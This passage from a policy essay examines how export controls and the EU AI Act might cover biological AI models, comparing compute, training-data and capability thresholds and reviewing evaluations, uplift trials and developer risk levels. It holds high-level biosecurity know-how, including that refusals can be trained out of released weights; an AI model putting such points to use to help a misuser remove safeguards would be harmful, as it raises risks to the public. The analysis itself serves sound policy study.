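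BIS set the threshold at 12 million units of "aggregate total processing performance", a measure of the combined speed of all the chips. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calculates that 758 of Nvidia's H100 chips would exceed it. A licence can also become necessary after the chips have arrived. If a data centre in Malaysia later starts providing that much computing power to a Chinese company, BIS treats the change in use as a transfer within Malaysia that needs authorisation.

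The rule regulates what happens to hardware after it is exported. It does not treat a prompt as an export, and its terms do not cover computing power rented from a data centre inside the United States. It also does not take a model's capabilities into account, so a data centre that stays below the threshold can run a biological model for a Chinese laboratory without a licence under this rule, however dangerous the model might be.

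The requirement has some indirect effect on models. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains that it also applies when the data centre's direct customer is from elsewhere but trains or supplies models for an end user in one of the restricted countries. A large service for Chinese users that runs on American chips in Singapore could therefore fall under the rule. Whether it did would depend on the amount of computing power, regardless of whether the chatbot was for online shopping or virology.

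Most biological models are too small for this to matter much. A company that rented just under the threshold in H100 chips and ran them at about 40 percent of their top speed would need about twelve weeks to perform the estimated 2.2 × 10^24 operations used to train the largest version of Evo 2. It could train a much smaller model like RoseTTAFold with a tiny fraction of that capacity.

The rule's legal basis is also open to question. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) contrasts it with the 2009 advice and notes that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed the new power. If courts uphold the rule, BIS may be more willing to regulate other remote services. But a ruling about chips in Malaysia would not settle the status of a model in Virginia, because the model, unlike the chips, never left the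 United States.

### Publishing the weights

The EAR's exclusion for published technology and software also covers some sharing before publication. A researcher may send a manuscript, a dataset or an algorithm to co-authors and reviewers abroad if she intends to make it public once a journal accepts it. The text does not mention model weights, but a laboratory that plans to publish its model could reasonably argue that they qualify too.

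The Harvard Law Review essay suggests that Anthropic might have relied on this exclusion in June by arguing that it had disseminated its models widely. The argument looks weak because Anthropic had let the public use its models but had not published the models themselves.

Under the exclusion, a model's weights are subject to the EAR until the developer makes them public. The ordinary rules do not require the developer to ask BIS before posting them. A control on open models would have to change this by requiring a licence before publication, because a later requirement would come too late to prevent the release.

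BIS has treated online publication as an export before, with encryption software. During the 1990s the American government considered strong encryption software a security risk and required a licence to export it, even if it was already public. The rules defined posting the software on the internet as an export unless the person posting it took adequate precautions against downloads from abroad.

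As a graduate student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program called Snuffle, and he wanted to publish its source code with a paper about it. The State Department, which then ran the encryption controls, told him he needed a licence. He sued in 1995, arguing that the requirement was a prior restraint, a rule that makes people get official permission before they speak. American courts are more suspicious of such rules than of punishment after publication.

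In *Bernstein v. United States*, a federal appeals panel ruled for Bernstein in May 1999 by two votes to one. The majority reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express scientific ideas to one another, much as mathematicians use equations. It also objected that the licensing system gave officials almost unlimited discretion, set no firm deadline for a final decision, and lacked effective supervision by a court. The panel stressed that its holding was narrow and that much software is not expressive.

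The decision lost its force as precedent when the appeals court withdrew it so that a larger panel could rehear the case. The government relaxed the rules in January 2000, before that hearing took place. Later that year, a different appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code. It also said that the government may consider what code does when it runs, and it did not decide whether the encryption controls were lawful.

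Model weights are a harder case for free speech than Snuffle, the encryption program at issue in Bernstein v. United States. People can read source code to learn a method, but they don't learn another scientist's ideas by reading forty billion numbers. A government lawyer would argue that weights are closer to a machine than to a paper. Opponents of controls would reply that scientists publish weights so that others can examine, test and build on their work, and that a rule against posting them restricts scientific communication even if the numbers mean little on their own. Both arguments have some force, and a court might protect the paper and the training code while allowing limits on the weights.

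The licensing procedure could matter as much as the status of weights. A rule that applied to a few models, set a short deadline for officials and gave developers quick access to a judge would avoid many of the faults the *Bernstein* panel found. The present system does not offer all of this. Congress has exempted most export-control decisions from the usual statute on court review of agencies, and the June letter set no published standard that another developer could use.

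BIS could also require notice instead of permission. After 2000, programmers could publish encryption source code once they had notified the government, and today they need to give notice only for non-standard encryption. A similar rule for biological models might require a developer to tell BIS some weeks before posting the weights. This would burden speech much less than requiring permission, but officials would need further power to stop a release that worried them.

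Under a more recent exception, adopted in 2020, BIS still controls certain files that a 3D printer or milling machine can use to make a gun's frame or receiver, even if someone has posted them publicly. The exception covers files that are ready for the machine, not general information about guns. A biological model's weights are further from the finished product, because a user still has to obtain a design, judge whether it will work and make it in a laboratory. Still, the exception shows that BIS can narrow the publication exclusion for one type of file by regulation, without a new statute.

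An export rule on posting model weights would affect Americans as well as foreigners. An ordinary public website cannot check the citizenship of everyone who downloads a file, and a file downloaded by an American may later be copied to a foreign server. The developer would have to verify each recipient or keep the weights private, so the rule would work much like a domestic limit on release.

### Why hosted models are easier to control

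The government can order the operator of a hosted model to restrict access, and the operator can do so at any time. The order in June was blunt partly because Anthropic had run Fable as a public service for only three days and had a vast number of users. A biological design service with a few hundred laboratories as customers could verify each one's identity and refuse some users without shutting out the rest. The main weakness of such controls is legal, since BIS has not established that answering a prompt is an export. Congress could fix this by passing something like the House bill.

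A new statute would do less to control open models. It might let BIS stop an American developer from posting weights in future, subject to the First Amendment, but BIS could not recall files that people have already copied. This is a serious limit in biology, where many of the leading tools are openly released.

Controlling only hosted use could make matters worse. A university group that wanted to offer its model to foreign scientists would face licensing requirements if it ran the model as a service, but not if it posted the weights. Posting is also cheaper for the group, because users pay for their own computing. The group would therefore have both a legal and a financial reason to post the weights, after which nobody could refuse a request to use the model.

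## Thresholds based on computing power and training data

An export control that covers only a few models needs a property that distinguishes them from the rest. The exporter has to be able to measure this property before releasing a model. Models above the threshold should be more useful to an attacker than models below it. A developer should not be able to avoid the control by making an easy change that leaves the model just as dangerous. The threshold should also stay meaningful for some years, since governments are slow to amend lists they have agreed with one another.

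A fermenter's capacity in litres meets these standards fairly well. The manufacturer knows the capacity, a larger vessel grows more bacteria, and a twenty-litre threshold will mean the same thing in ten years. However, buyers can evade the threshold by ordering many smaller vessels.

Regulators have mostly based thresholds for AI models on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used in training. Some biosecurity researchers would rather base them on the training data. A developer can usually find both in its own records, without testing what the model can do.

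### Counting the operations

The estimate that BIS used for its entry on model weights also works for many biological models:

training compute (FLOP) ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens processed

A token is the smallest unit a model reads. In a DNA model it is typically one letter, and in a protein model it usually stands for one amino acid.

ESM3, a model from the company EvolutionaryScale, is a good test case because its developers published how much computing power and data they used to train it. The model represents a protein by its amino acid sequence, its three-dimensional structure and keywords for its function. During training, the developers hid parts of these descriptions and had the model fill them in. A user can also give it a partial description, such as a few amino acids from the working part of an enzyme, and ask it to generate a whole protein that holds them in place.

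*Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model* (Hayes, Rao and colleagues, 2024) describes three sizes of ESM3. The largest has 98.5 billion parameters and processed about 1.8 trillion tokens during training, so the formula gives 1.06 × 10^24 operations, close to the developers' figure of 1.07 × 10^24. The developers trained the smallest size, with 1.4 billion parameters, in a short run of 6.7 × 10^20 operations and a longer one of 2.7 × 10^21.

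The formula uses the number of tokens a model processes during training, which is easy to confuse with the number of unique tokens in the training set. ESM3's training set contained 771 billion unique tokens. The largest model processed more than twice that number because it was trained on much of the data repeatedly, while the smallest processed less than half of it. Using 771 billion for both would underestimate the largest model's compute by more than half and overestimate the smallest model's at least twofold.

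Confusing two versions of a model can cause a much bigger error. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) gives 1.07 × 10^24 operations for the smallest ESM3 model and concludes that it exceeds a 10^23 threshold by an order of magnitude. But that figure is for the 98-billion-parameter model, as EvolutionaryScale's announcement, *ESM3*, confirms. The smallest model is below that threshold by a factor of at least 37.

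BIS's entry sometimes counted the operations used to generate training data, and a threshold for biological models would need its own rule on this. Scientists have determined relatively few protein structures by experiment, so ESM3's developers added structures predicted by other AI models and sequences generated by another model. Counting the operations used to produce that data would raise ESM3's total, but an exporter who uses a public database of predictions may not know how many operations were used to produce it.

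For the largest version of Evo 2, the formula gave about 2.2 × 10^24 operations. The estimate for a smaller version, with 7 billion parameters, is less certain. *Beyond the Black Box*, a study of variants in a single human gene, gives its training data as 9.3 trillion letters, which would mean 3.9 × 10^23 operations. That figure is probably for the larger model, and the smaller one may have been trained on much less data. It would reach 10^23 operations after about 2.4 trillion letters.

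| Model | Can anyone download the weights? | Tokens processed | Training compute (FLOP) | Above 10^23? | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESM3 1.4B | Yes, in a filtered version | 80 or 320 billion | 6.7 × 10^20 or 2.7 × 10^21 | No | No |
| ESM3 98B | No | 1.8 trillion | 1.07 × 10^24 | Yes | No |
| Evo 2 7B | Yes | At most 9.3 trillion | At most 3.9 × 10^23 | Uncertain | No |
| Evo 2 40B | Yes | About 9.3 trillion | About 2.2 × 10^24 | Yes | No |

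### The American and European thresholds

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set a threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. For other models it used 10^26, the figure that BIS later chose for its export control entry on model weights. Developers of models above these thresholds had to report to the government but did not need permission to release them. The Trump administration has since revoked the order, as the Elcano Royal Institute's *Risk without borders* notes.

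The biological threshold would have covered ESM3 98B and Evo 2 40B, but not ESM3 1.4B or RoseTTAFold. Moulange and colleagues correctly concluded that the order would have missed RoseTTAFold, but they put the model fifteen orders of magnitude below the threshold because they compared its number of parameters with a limit on operations. RoseTTAFold was trained for four weeks on eight chips, each capable of at most about 125 trillion operations a second. Its training therefore took no more than about 2.4 × 10^21 operations, roughly a fortieth of the threshold, and a well-funded laboratory could make up that difference.

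The EU's AI Act regulates models on the European market, not exports, but it also uses compute to decide which developers have extra duties. Under the European Commission's non-binding guidelines, a model normally counts as "general-purpose" if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Its developer must then keep documentation and share information with regulators. Above 10^25 operations, the Act treats a general-purpose model as posing "systemic risk". Its developer must also assess and reduce dangers such as the model lowering the barriers to biological weapons.

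The language test appears to exclude ESM3 98B, which easily exceeds 10^23 operations but generates proteins, not text. Hopkins (2025), in *Biological AI Is Slipping Through Europe’s AI Law*, suggests that the Commission could declare protein sequences a language, since the guidelines never say that the language must be human. Qureshi and colleagues also want the Act to cover ESM3, but doubt that the current text allows this. Hopkins's reading is possible but probably not what the Commission meant, because the guidelines justify the language test on the grounds that people use language to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and they give models of weather or physical systems as examples outside the category.

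Her other suggestion relies on an exception for models that fail the normal test but show "significant generality" and can do a wide range of distinct tasks. ESM3 can design proteins, predict their structures and label their functions, but these tasks all concern proteins, and the Act doesn't specify whether tasks within one field are distinct enough.

The Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk even if its training took fewer than 10^25 operations. The Act's criteria for this decision mention biological sequences as a type of input and output, so the legislators evidently had biological models in mind. However, the Commission can designate only models that already count as general-purpose, so a biological model would still have to pass the language test first.

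Even if the Commission accepted proteins as a language, the 10^23 threshold would not cover the version of ESM3 that anyone can download. It would cover the 98-billion-parameter version, but EvolutionaryScale offers that only as a service and can already deny access to particular users. Evo 2 40B is a better target for a compute threshold because it is large and openly available.

### Does more compute mean more danger?

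Officials can infer something about a biological model's capability from the compute used to train it. Hayes and colleagues found that larger versions of ESM3 solved harder design problems, and that the performance gap between the three sizes grew after they trained all three further to follow instructions. Of two models trained on the same data, the one trained with more compute will usually be more capable.

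But training data differs between models. Before releasing the open version of ESM3, its developers removed from its training data proteins found only in viruses, as well as proteins from organisms and toxins on the US government's list of dangerous agents. This removed 10.6 million sequences, a small number compared with the 2.78 billion natural proteins used to train the largest model. They also removed 14 percent of the function keywords so that users could not request proteins using terms related to viruses or toxins.

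The developers then compared this model with one trained using the same compute but no filter. Both models predicted how single mutations would affect proteins, and the developers checked the predictions against laboratory measurements. A score of 1 means a model ranked the mutations perfectly, and a score of 0 means its ranking was no better than chance. On viral proteins, the filtered model scored 0.17 and the unfiltered model scored 0.28. On other proteins, the filtered model scored 0.45 and the unfiltered model scored 0.46.

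A compute threshold would treat these two models identically, although one is clearly better with viruses. An older statistical method that uses no deep learning also beat the filtered model on the viral proteins, and no plausible compute threshold would cover it. Predicting the effect of a mutation falls far short of making a weapon, and even the unfiltered model was not very good at it. The comparison is still useful because the developers changed the data while holding compute constant, and people who study only finished models can rarely do that.

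The lower threshold in the American order covered only models trained mainly on biological sequences, which created another problem. If a company trained a general-purpose model with 2 × 10^25 operations and used an eighth of them on DNA and protein sequences, it would have used more compute on biology than Evo 2's developers did, but the lower threshold would not apply. A developer could therefore avoid the lower threshold by adding enough ordinary text to the training data.

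Compute thresholds also go out of date quickly. In June 2024, EvolutionaryScale believed that ESM3 had used more compute than any earlier biological model. Evo 2, described in a preprint the following February, used about twice as much. The 758 advanced chips that would exceed the limit in the November 2026 chip rule could perform 10^23 operations in about four days. A threshold that covers only a handful of models today may therefore cover much routine research in a few years. Meanwhile, developers learn to get the same abilities from fewer operations. Officials can't both raise the threshold to spare harmless models and lower it to catch efficient ones.

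### Drawing the line by training data

The ESM3 comparison suggests looking at a model's training data. Evo 2's developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes humans, other animals and plants. They kept bacteria-infecting viruses, which scientists use in research and as possible treatments for infections. The finished model did poorly at predicting the effects of changes in viruses that infect humans, although further training can restore some of that ability.

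Filtering training data affects some abilities more than others. When ESM3's developers tested the filtered open model on the structures of viral proteins, it scored 0.63 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.66 for the unfiltered model. It seems that a model can learn from other proteins much of what it needs to predict a viral protein's shape, while predicting how well a mutated viral protein will work depends more on training on viruses. A rule based on training data would therefore track some dangers better than others.

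In February 2026, Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, proposed sorting biological data into five Biosecurity Data Levels. The name echoes the biosafety levels of laboratories, but the two systems are unrelated. Each level depends on what an AI model could learn from the data:

- **Level 0** covers the vast majority of biological data, which anyone could use without restriction.
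- **Level 1** covers data that would teach a model the general patterns of viruses that infect eukaryotes, such as their genomes and protein structures. Providers would manage access and keep logs.
- **Level 2** covers data on how viruses that could cause pandemics in animals spread between species, survive in the environment or escape detection. Users would have to prove who they are.
- **Level 3** covers data on what makes viruses that infect humans more or less transmissible, harmful or resistant to immunity and medicines. Someone would have to approve each use.
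- **Level 4** covers data on variants of potential pandemic viruses that are worse in such respects than the known natural forms. Users would have to pass screening first.

At the top two levels, researchers would work in a "trusted research environment", a secure computing system where they bring their code and may take out only results that someone has checked. Health researchers in England already use such a system to study patients' records. The operator could also stop researchers from taking out the weights of models trained on the most hazardous data. The data rule would then control the model too, and no one would have to decide whether the model itself was dangerous.

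The proposal covers only newly created data. An independent board would write the detailed rules, and scientists would classify their data before collecting it. They would get a decision within a guaranteed time and could appeal. Bloomfield and colleagues would also lift the restrictions for a pathogen causing a serious outbreak, because researchers would need to share data quickly.

### Why restrict data and not models?

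Bloomfield and colleagues argue that computing power and programming skill are now widely available, while good biological data remains expensive and takes expertise to produce. Someone training a model on the effects of thousands of mutations needs a laboratory to measure those effects, or access to existing measurements. A rule on data would therefore affect fewer people than a rule on everyone who can train a model.

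They also think it would help open science, because developers have less reason to keep their weights private if nobody can easily obtain the data needed to give a model dangerous abilities. The rules might improve the data too, since scientists would have to record it in a standard form. This benefit is plausible but speculative, because nobody has yet run such a system for training large biological models.

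The argument is weakest where it assumes that a model needs data closely related to the ability in question. Bloomfield and colleagues point out that some models already predict from sequences alone how well a virus will function, without measurements of what each mutation does. If large models can infer more and more from harmless or already public data, restricting new measurements will achieve less. Bloomfield and colleagues call their levels hypotheses and ask for experiments like the ESM3 comparison, in which developers train models with and without one kind of data and measure the difference.

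### Data levels as an export threshold

The proposal concerns access to data, but an export list could use the same levels to define controlled models. An entry might cover the weights of any biological model trained on data at or above a chosen level. A laboratory that assembled its own dataset could apply this rule easily because it knows what the dataset contains. The developer of a general-purpose model would find it harder, because a large collection of web pages and scientific papers may contain restricted measurements that nobody has noticed.

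The choice of level would greatly affect which models are controlled. A threshold at level 1 would exempt both versions of Evo 2 and the open version of ESM3, because their developers filtered viruses out of the training data. It would probably cover ESM3 98B, since Hayes and colleagues describe the filter only for the open version. But it would also cover many ordinary tools trained on viral proteins among other data, including tools for designing vaccines. The compute threshold of 10^23, by contrast, would cover Evo 2 40B because of its size, despite the filtering.

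A threshold at level 3 would be narrower, provided exporters could tell which data it covers. The draft definition includes viral sequences with "functional annotations". ESM3 was trained on proteins labelled with routine keywords for their function, and it isn't clear whether such labels would count. Bloomfield and colleagues criticise existing research rules for relying on what scientists can "reasonably anticipate", because people judge that differently, but their own levels use the same phrase. They intend the board to replace it with lists of virus families, kinds of data and minimum quantities. An export entry would need these details even more, since an exporter who misjudges may face penalties.

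An entry of this kind would be fairly hard to evade by making a model smaller or training it more efficiently, because neither changes the data the model learned from. A developer could more easily evade it by lying about that data. An official can estimate a model's compute from its size and the chips its developer rented, but usually cannot tell from a file of weights whether a particular dataset was used in training. Logs kept by a trusted research environment would help officials check the use of data held there, but not data the developer had collected elsewhere.

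Restricting new data would not affect the virus genomes that have accumulated in open databases for decades. An export entry could still cover new models trained on those genomes, because it would control the models rather than the databases. If a model were trained on restricted new data, officials could control the data as well as the model. The data would remain unpublished, so the exclusion that puts public databases outside American export rules would not apply, but officials would still need a list entry that described the data.

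Bloomfield and colleagues say that their system can work in the long run only if every country with significant biological research laboratories takes part. Otherwise a scientist in a country without restrictions could publish the same measurements, and developers everywhere could train on them.

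## Thresholds based on what a model can do

Compute and training data are only indirect evidence of what a model can do. A capability threshold would use a direct test, and any model that reached a set score would need a licence. The list entry would have to specify the test, the score and how the model is run during the test, because changing any of these changes which models need a licence.

A model's score on a capability test can depend on which questions it will answer. OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind-6, a model for biology and drug development, in October 2026. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026), it has the same weights as GPT-6 Astra, then the company's main model, and OpenAI changed only what it would answer and who could use it. On a test of knowledge about biological risks, Rosalind got 78.3% of the questions right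 and refused 9.4%, while Astra got 63.3% right and refused 29.2%.

A licence requirement for weights should treat the two models alike, since a recipient could often train the refusals away. The tester therefore needs a version without safeguards, or a way to correct for refusals. OpenAI counts every refusal as a correct answer, which raises Rosalind's score to 85.0%, above the 80% that the company takes as a sign of "High" capability. A control on hosted access could reasonably treat the two models differently.

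A test might measure what a model knows, how well it performs a design task, or how much it helps a person do laboratory work. A model can do well on one of these measures and poorly on another.

### Answers to hard questions

The best-known knowledge test in this field is the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about practical problems in virology laboratories. For each question, the model or person has to pick every correct statement from a list. Someone guessing at random on a list of four would be right one time in 16, so even specialists get low scores. Chan and colleagues report that virologists scored 22.1% on questions in their own areas, while the best model tested scored 43.8%. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that this model did better than 94% of the experts.

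Tests like this would suit an export list fairly well because they are cheap and a tester can put the same questions to every new model within days. But experts write the questions, so each one already describes the problem clearly and in the right technical terms. A beginner whose experiment has failed may not know which details matter, and may not notice when the model's answer is wrong. The score also doesn't measure whether the user could obtain the materials or carry out the advice by hand.

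Scores also depend on small details of how a test is run. SecureBio, a research organisation that tests models for AI companies, scored GPT-6 Astra at 61.6% on another test, World Class Biology. OpenAI later corrected this to 59.2% because the model could search the web during the test and the models it was compared with could not. If an export list had set its threshold at 60%, this correction would have removed the licence requirement.

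### Designs that work

Most biological AI models cannot answer questions about a failed experiment, so a tester has to give them a design or prediction task and then check the result by computer or in a laboratory.

Researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used the models Evo and Evo 2 to generate the genomes of 16 viable viruses. They started from a small, well-studied bacteriophage (or phage), a virus that infects bacteria. The new phages infected and killed *E. coli*, according to *Silicon meets DNA* in the Hindustan Times. Before this, models had mostly designed single proteins or short groups of genes. A genome is much harder to design because all its parts have to work together.

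The result is still a long way from a weapon. Chan and colleagues distinguish between designing a working protein, generating a whole genome, producing a viable organism and producing a dangerous one. To cause a catastrophe, a virus would also need other traits, such as replicating well in people and spreading between them. Chan and colleagues also cite later work by Black and others, who found that Evo 2's viable phage genomes stayed close to known sequences.

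The phage experiment is hard to turn into a threshold. The scientists contributed to its success by choosing the starting virus and testing the designs. An official would also need to know how many designs failed, because 16 successes in 20 attempts would suggest a more capable model than 16 in thousands. Directly testing whether a model can design a human pathogen would require making the pathogen, so testers have to use harmless substitutes and infer from the results what the model could do. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), for example, includes a test in which the model predicts the function of variants of a human protein.

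The Global Risk Index, by RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, compares 57 leading biological tools instead of setting one model a task. It found that most of them were at least partly open. The researchers also rated the tools for abilities relevant to misuse. Chan and colleagues report that 61.5% of the tools classed as potentially dangerous were fully open, a share that would fit 8 tools out of 13 or 16 out of 26. The researchers found no correlation between a tool's misuse-relevant abilities and its accessibility, so developers do not seem to have kept the more worrying tools closed.

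An index like this could help officials decide which tools to examine first. It is weaker as a basis for licensing, because a tool can rank above most others and still give an attacker little practical help.

General-purpose models can now do some of the same design work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* describes an internal model that matched or beat specialised models on many protein-design tasks, using only reasoning and ordinary code. In laboratory tests, proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs showed signs of binding to five targets. Specialised models helped supply sequences and choose candidates for these tests, and they remained clearly better than the GPT-6 models at predicting a protein's full structure. Still, a threshold for design ability should apply to every model that can do the task, whatever data its developer trained it on.

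### Novices in a real laboratory

Uplift is closest to what an export control is meant to prevent, but hardest to measure. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest laboratory trial so far. The trial randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to two groups. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off.

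Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Nobody taught them the techniques or told them which materials to use. The trial used a harmless virus that is common in gene therapy. The main measure was whether a participant completed the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

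Only four of the 77 people with AI models (5.2%) managed this, compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The AI group did better at growing cells (68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3%), but this difference could also have been due to chance. When Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks, they estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with models modestly reducing the chance of success or more than doubling it.

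The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn most beginners into competent virologists, but it was too small to be more than weak evidence that they made no difference. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. Because so few people finished, a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success.

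The trial may also understate what models can do today. Its participants used models that are now more than a year old, and 40% of those with access never uploaded an image to ask what they were looking at. However, Hong and colleagues left out some of the hardest parts of a real attempt, such as obtaining the materials and setting up a laboratory, and participants did not have to combine the tasks into one continuous project.

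Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. This fits the common view that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people learn by watching and practising. But Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues at SecureBio and RAND later studied the participants' transcripts and found that the models also often gave wrong advice, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. This matters for a threshold because developers can correct wrong advice in the next model much more easily than they can give a user manual skill.

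Results are very different for tasks done on a computer. Zhang and colleagues gave 57 beginners difficult biology tasks that needed no laboratory, and beginners with access to models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. Beginners with models also outscored experts on three of the four tests that both groups took. The comparison is a little unfair to the experts, who had 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the beginners had ample time. Models working alone often did better than the beginners using them.

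The two experiments used models from roughly the same period, including OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4, so newer models cannot explain the difference in results. Much of the difference probably comes from the tasks, since a good answer from the model completed most of the task in Zhang's experiment, while participants in Hong's still had to do the lab work. If officials set a threshold using computer-based tests alone, they would probably overestimate how much a model helps a beginner in practice.

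Laboratory automation may narrow this gap. Chan and colleagues describe experiments in which a robot followed a script written by an OpenAI model and assembled DNA with the expected sequence. Such a robot reduces the manual skill a person needs, but they still have to obtain the robot and the materials.

A laboratory trial would be impractical as a routine test for export licensing. To have a 90% chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate, from 6.6% to 13.2%, officials would need about 350 people in each group, by the standard formula for comparing two proportions. The trial would take eight weeks, and developers release new models more often than that. Trials would be more useful for checking whether cheaper tests predict success in the laboratory.

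### Whether small advantages add up

According to Qureshi and colleagues' summary, Peppin and colleagues argued in 2025 that current biological tools are capable but unlikely to increase real-world risk, because an attacker has to complete a long chain of steps and a tool that helps with some of them leaves the others as hard as before. Peppin and colleagues also say the risk is difficult to assess because there are few robust models of how an attack would unfold.

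Qureshi and colleagues reply that a tool can matter without removing any single obstacle. They divide an attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent, and judge that the protein model ESM3 could make four of them easier. They rely on Sandberg and Nelson (2020), who showed mathematically that easing several steps raises the chance of success under certain assumptions about how capable different groups of attackers are.

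A simple calculation shows why. If the steps are independent, the chance of completing all of them is the product of the separate chances:

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₇

Suppose an attempt has seven steps, each with a 30% chance of success. The chance of completing all seven is then about 1 in 4,600. If a tool raises the chance to 45% for four of the steps, the overall chance rises to about 1 in 900. Making four steps one and a half times as likely to succeed therefore makes the whole attempt about five times as likely to succeed.

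The sceptics can accept this arithmetic. If one of the other steps has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, perhaps because the attacker cannot obtain a dangerous agent, the tool still multiplies the overall chance of success by five, but that chance stays below one in a million. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether some step remains nearly impossible without expert skill or special materials, and partly about whether tools ease the steps. Qureshi and colleagues call their ratings for ESM3 subjective, and some of the four steps involve physical work that a protein model can affect only indirectly.

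The trial by Hong and colleagues gives a little evidence on this. They divided four of their tasks into 22 smaller stages, and for 21 of these, a larger share of the AI group than of the other group completed the stage. This fits the pattern of small advantages that Qureshi and colleagues describe, but it did not lead to more people finishing the central tasks. Only nine people finished them in total, so the trial cannot show whether the advantages would add up in a larger group.

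A model can be dangerous without solving the whole problem. But this doesn't give officials a threshold, because almost any useful laboratory software makes some step easier. They would still need evidence that the model's combined effect across steps is large.

### The developers' own levels

AI companies already sort their general-purpose models by biological capability. OpenAI's two highest levels are High and Critical. In the 2025 version of its framework, a model was High if it could meaningfully help people with basic training create known biological or chemical threats, and Critical if, among other things, it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat.

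Anthropic makes a similar distinction. *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on the company's policy, defines CB-1 as the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain weapons that could cause catastrophic damage and use them. CB-2 is the ability to replace the rare expertise that a well-resourced team would otherwise need to develop new weapons.

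Companies now apply the lower levels to more than a few models, including cheaper ones. In its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published in July, OpenAI treated all three GPT-5.6 models as High in biology, including Luna, the cheapest. It did the same for both GPT-6.2 models in November. Anthropic judged that Claude Sonnet 5, a mid-priced model, gave limited help to people who otherwise lacked the ability to develop such weapons, but it treats the model's successor, Claude Sonnet 5.5, as having CB-1 capabilities.

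Neither company has said that a released model reaches the higher level in biology. Anthropic treats Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities. It was less certain about Claude Mythos 5. It decided that the model did not reach CB-2, but thought that a version without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. An export official might well have concluded from the same evidence that Mythos 5 did reach CB-2.

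The companies are still working out how to test for the higher level. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate sets of tests for High and Critical biology, and others that are only informational. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes the card's descriptions of several new tests. In one, GPT-6.2 Astra had to plan and run weeks of simulated laboratory work, including changing the DNA of three harmless organisms. OpenAI says it has not yet decided what result would be worrying.

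In another exercise, OpenAI gave two leading experts in pandemic science a version of the model without safeguards. The experts used simple, open-ended prompts to test whether it would suggest new biological threats, and concluded that it struggled to combine known ideas in creative ways. This is useful evidence of how much the model would help an attacker who is looking for ideas, but weaker evidence of how much it would help an expert who already has an idea and is stuck on a difficult part of it. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, doubts that the GPT-6.2 models deserve the Critical label in biology, but is not confident that they don't.

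Unlike an export list, these levels help a company decide which safeguards its own product needs. The company can apply a level as a precaution when the evidence is unclear. If the government attached a licence requirement to the levels, companies would have a reason to apply them less readily.

### Which threshold would justify a licence?

An export control could use any of three thresholds: the model helps novices with known agents, it helps experts with new agents, or it clearly improves on the best open model. The table shows how five models, the last of them hypothetical, might fare under each threshold.

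| Model | Helps novices with known agents | Helps experts with new agents | Clearly better than the best open model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Yes, by OpenAI's assessment | No, by OpenAI's assessment | Depends on the test |
| Claude Opus 5 | Yes, by Anthropic's assessment | No, by Anthropic's assessment | Depends on the test |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Yes, by OpenAI's assessment | No, by OpenAI's assessment | Less likely |
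| Evo 2 40B | Unlikely, since using it takes expertise | Not shown | No, since it is open itself |
| A small private model that is very good at predicting one dangerous trait | Unlikely | Possibly | Yes, on that task |

**Help to novices with known agents.** This threshold covers the largest number of possible attackers. It would also cover most of the leading general-purpose models, including cheap ones used for everyday work. An export licence is a poor way to deal with novices because it regulates who may receive a model in other countries, and a novice attacker may well live in the same country as the developer. Safeguards that apply to every user, such as refusals and account checks, would do more than a licence to stop novices.

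**Help to experts with new agents.** Export controls have traditionally aimed at foreign weapons programmes, which have trained scientists and laboratories. Chan and colleagues expect AI to give such programmes a smaller relative advantage than it gives beginners, since they can already do a great deal, but think that even a modest improvement could matter more in absolute terms. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who were using Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*. This suggests that companies cannot assume all risky users are amateurs, though it does not show that Claude gave the scientists any real advantage.

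The evidence needed to apply this threshold is hard to gather. Few suitable experts are available to take part in a trial, and asking them to make a new pathogen would be unsafe. Officials would have to combine results from harmless design tasks with specialists' judgement, so two reasonable panels might disagree about the same model, as the case of Mythos 5 suggests.

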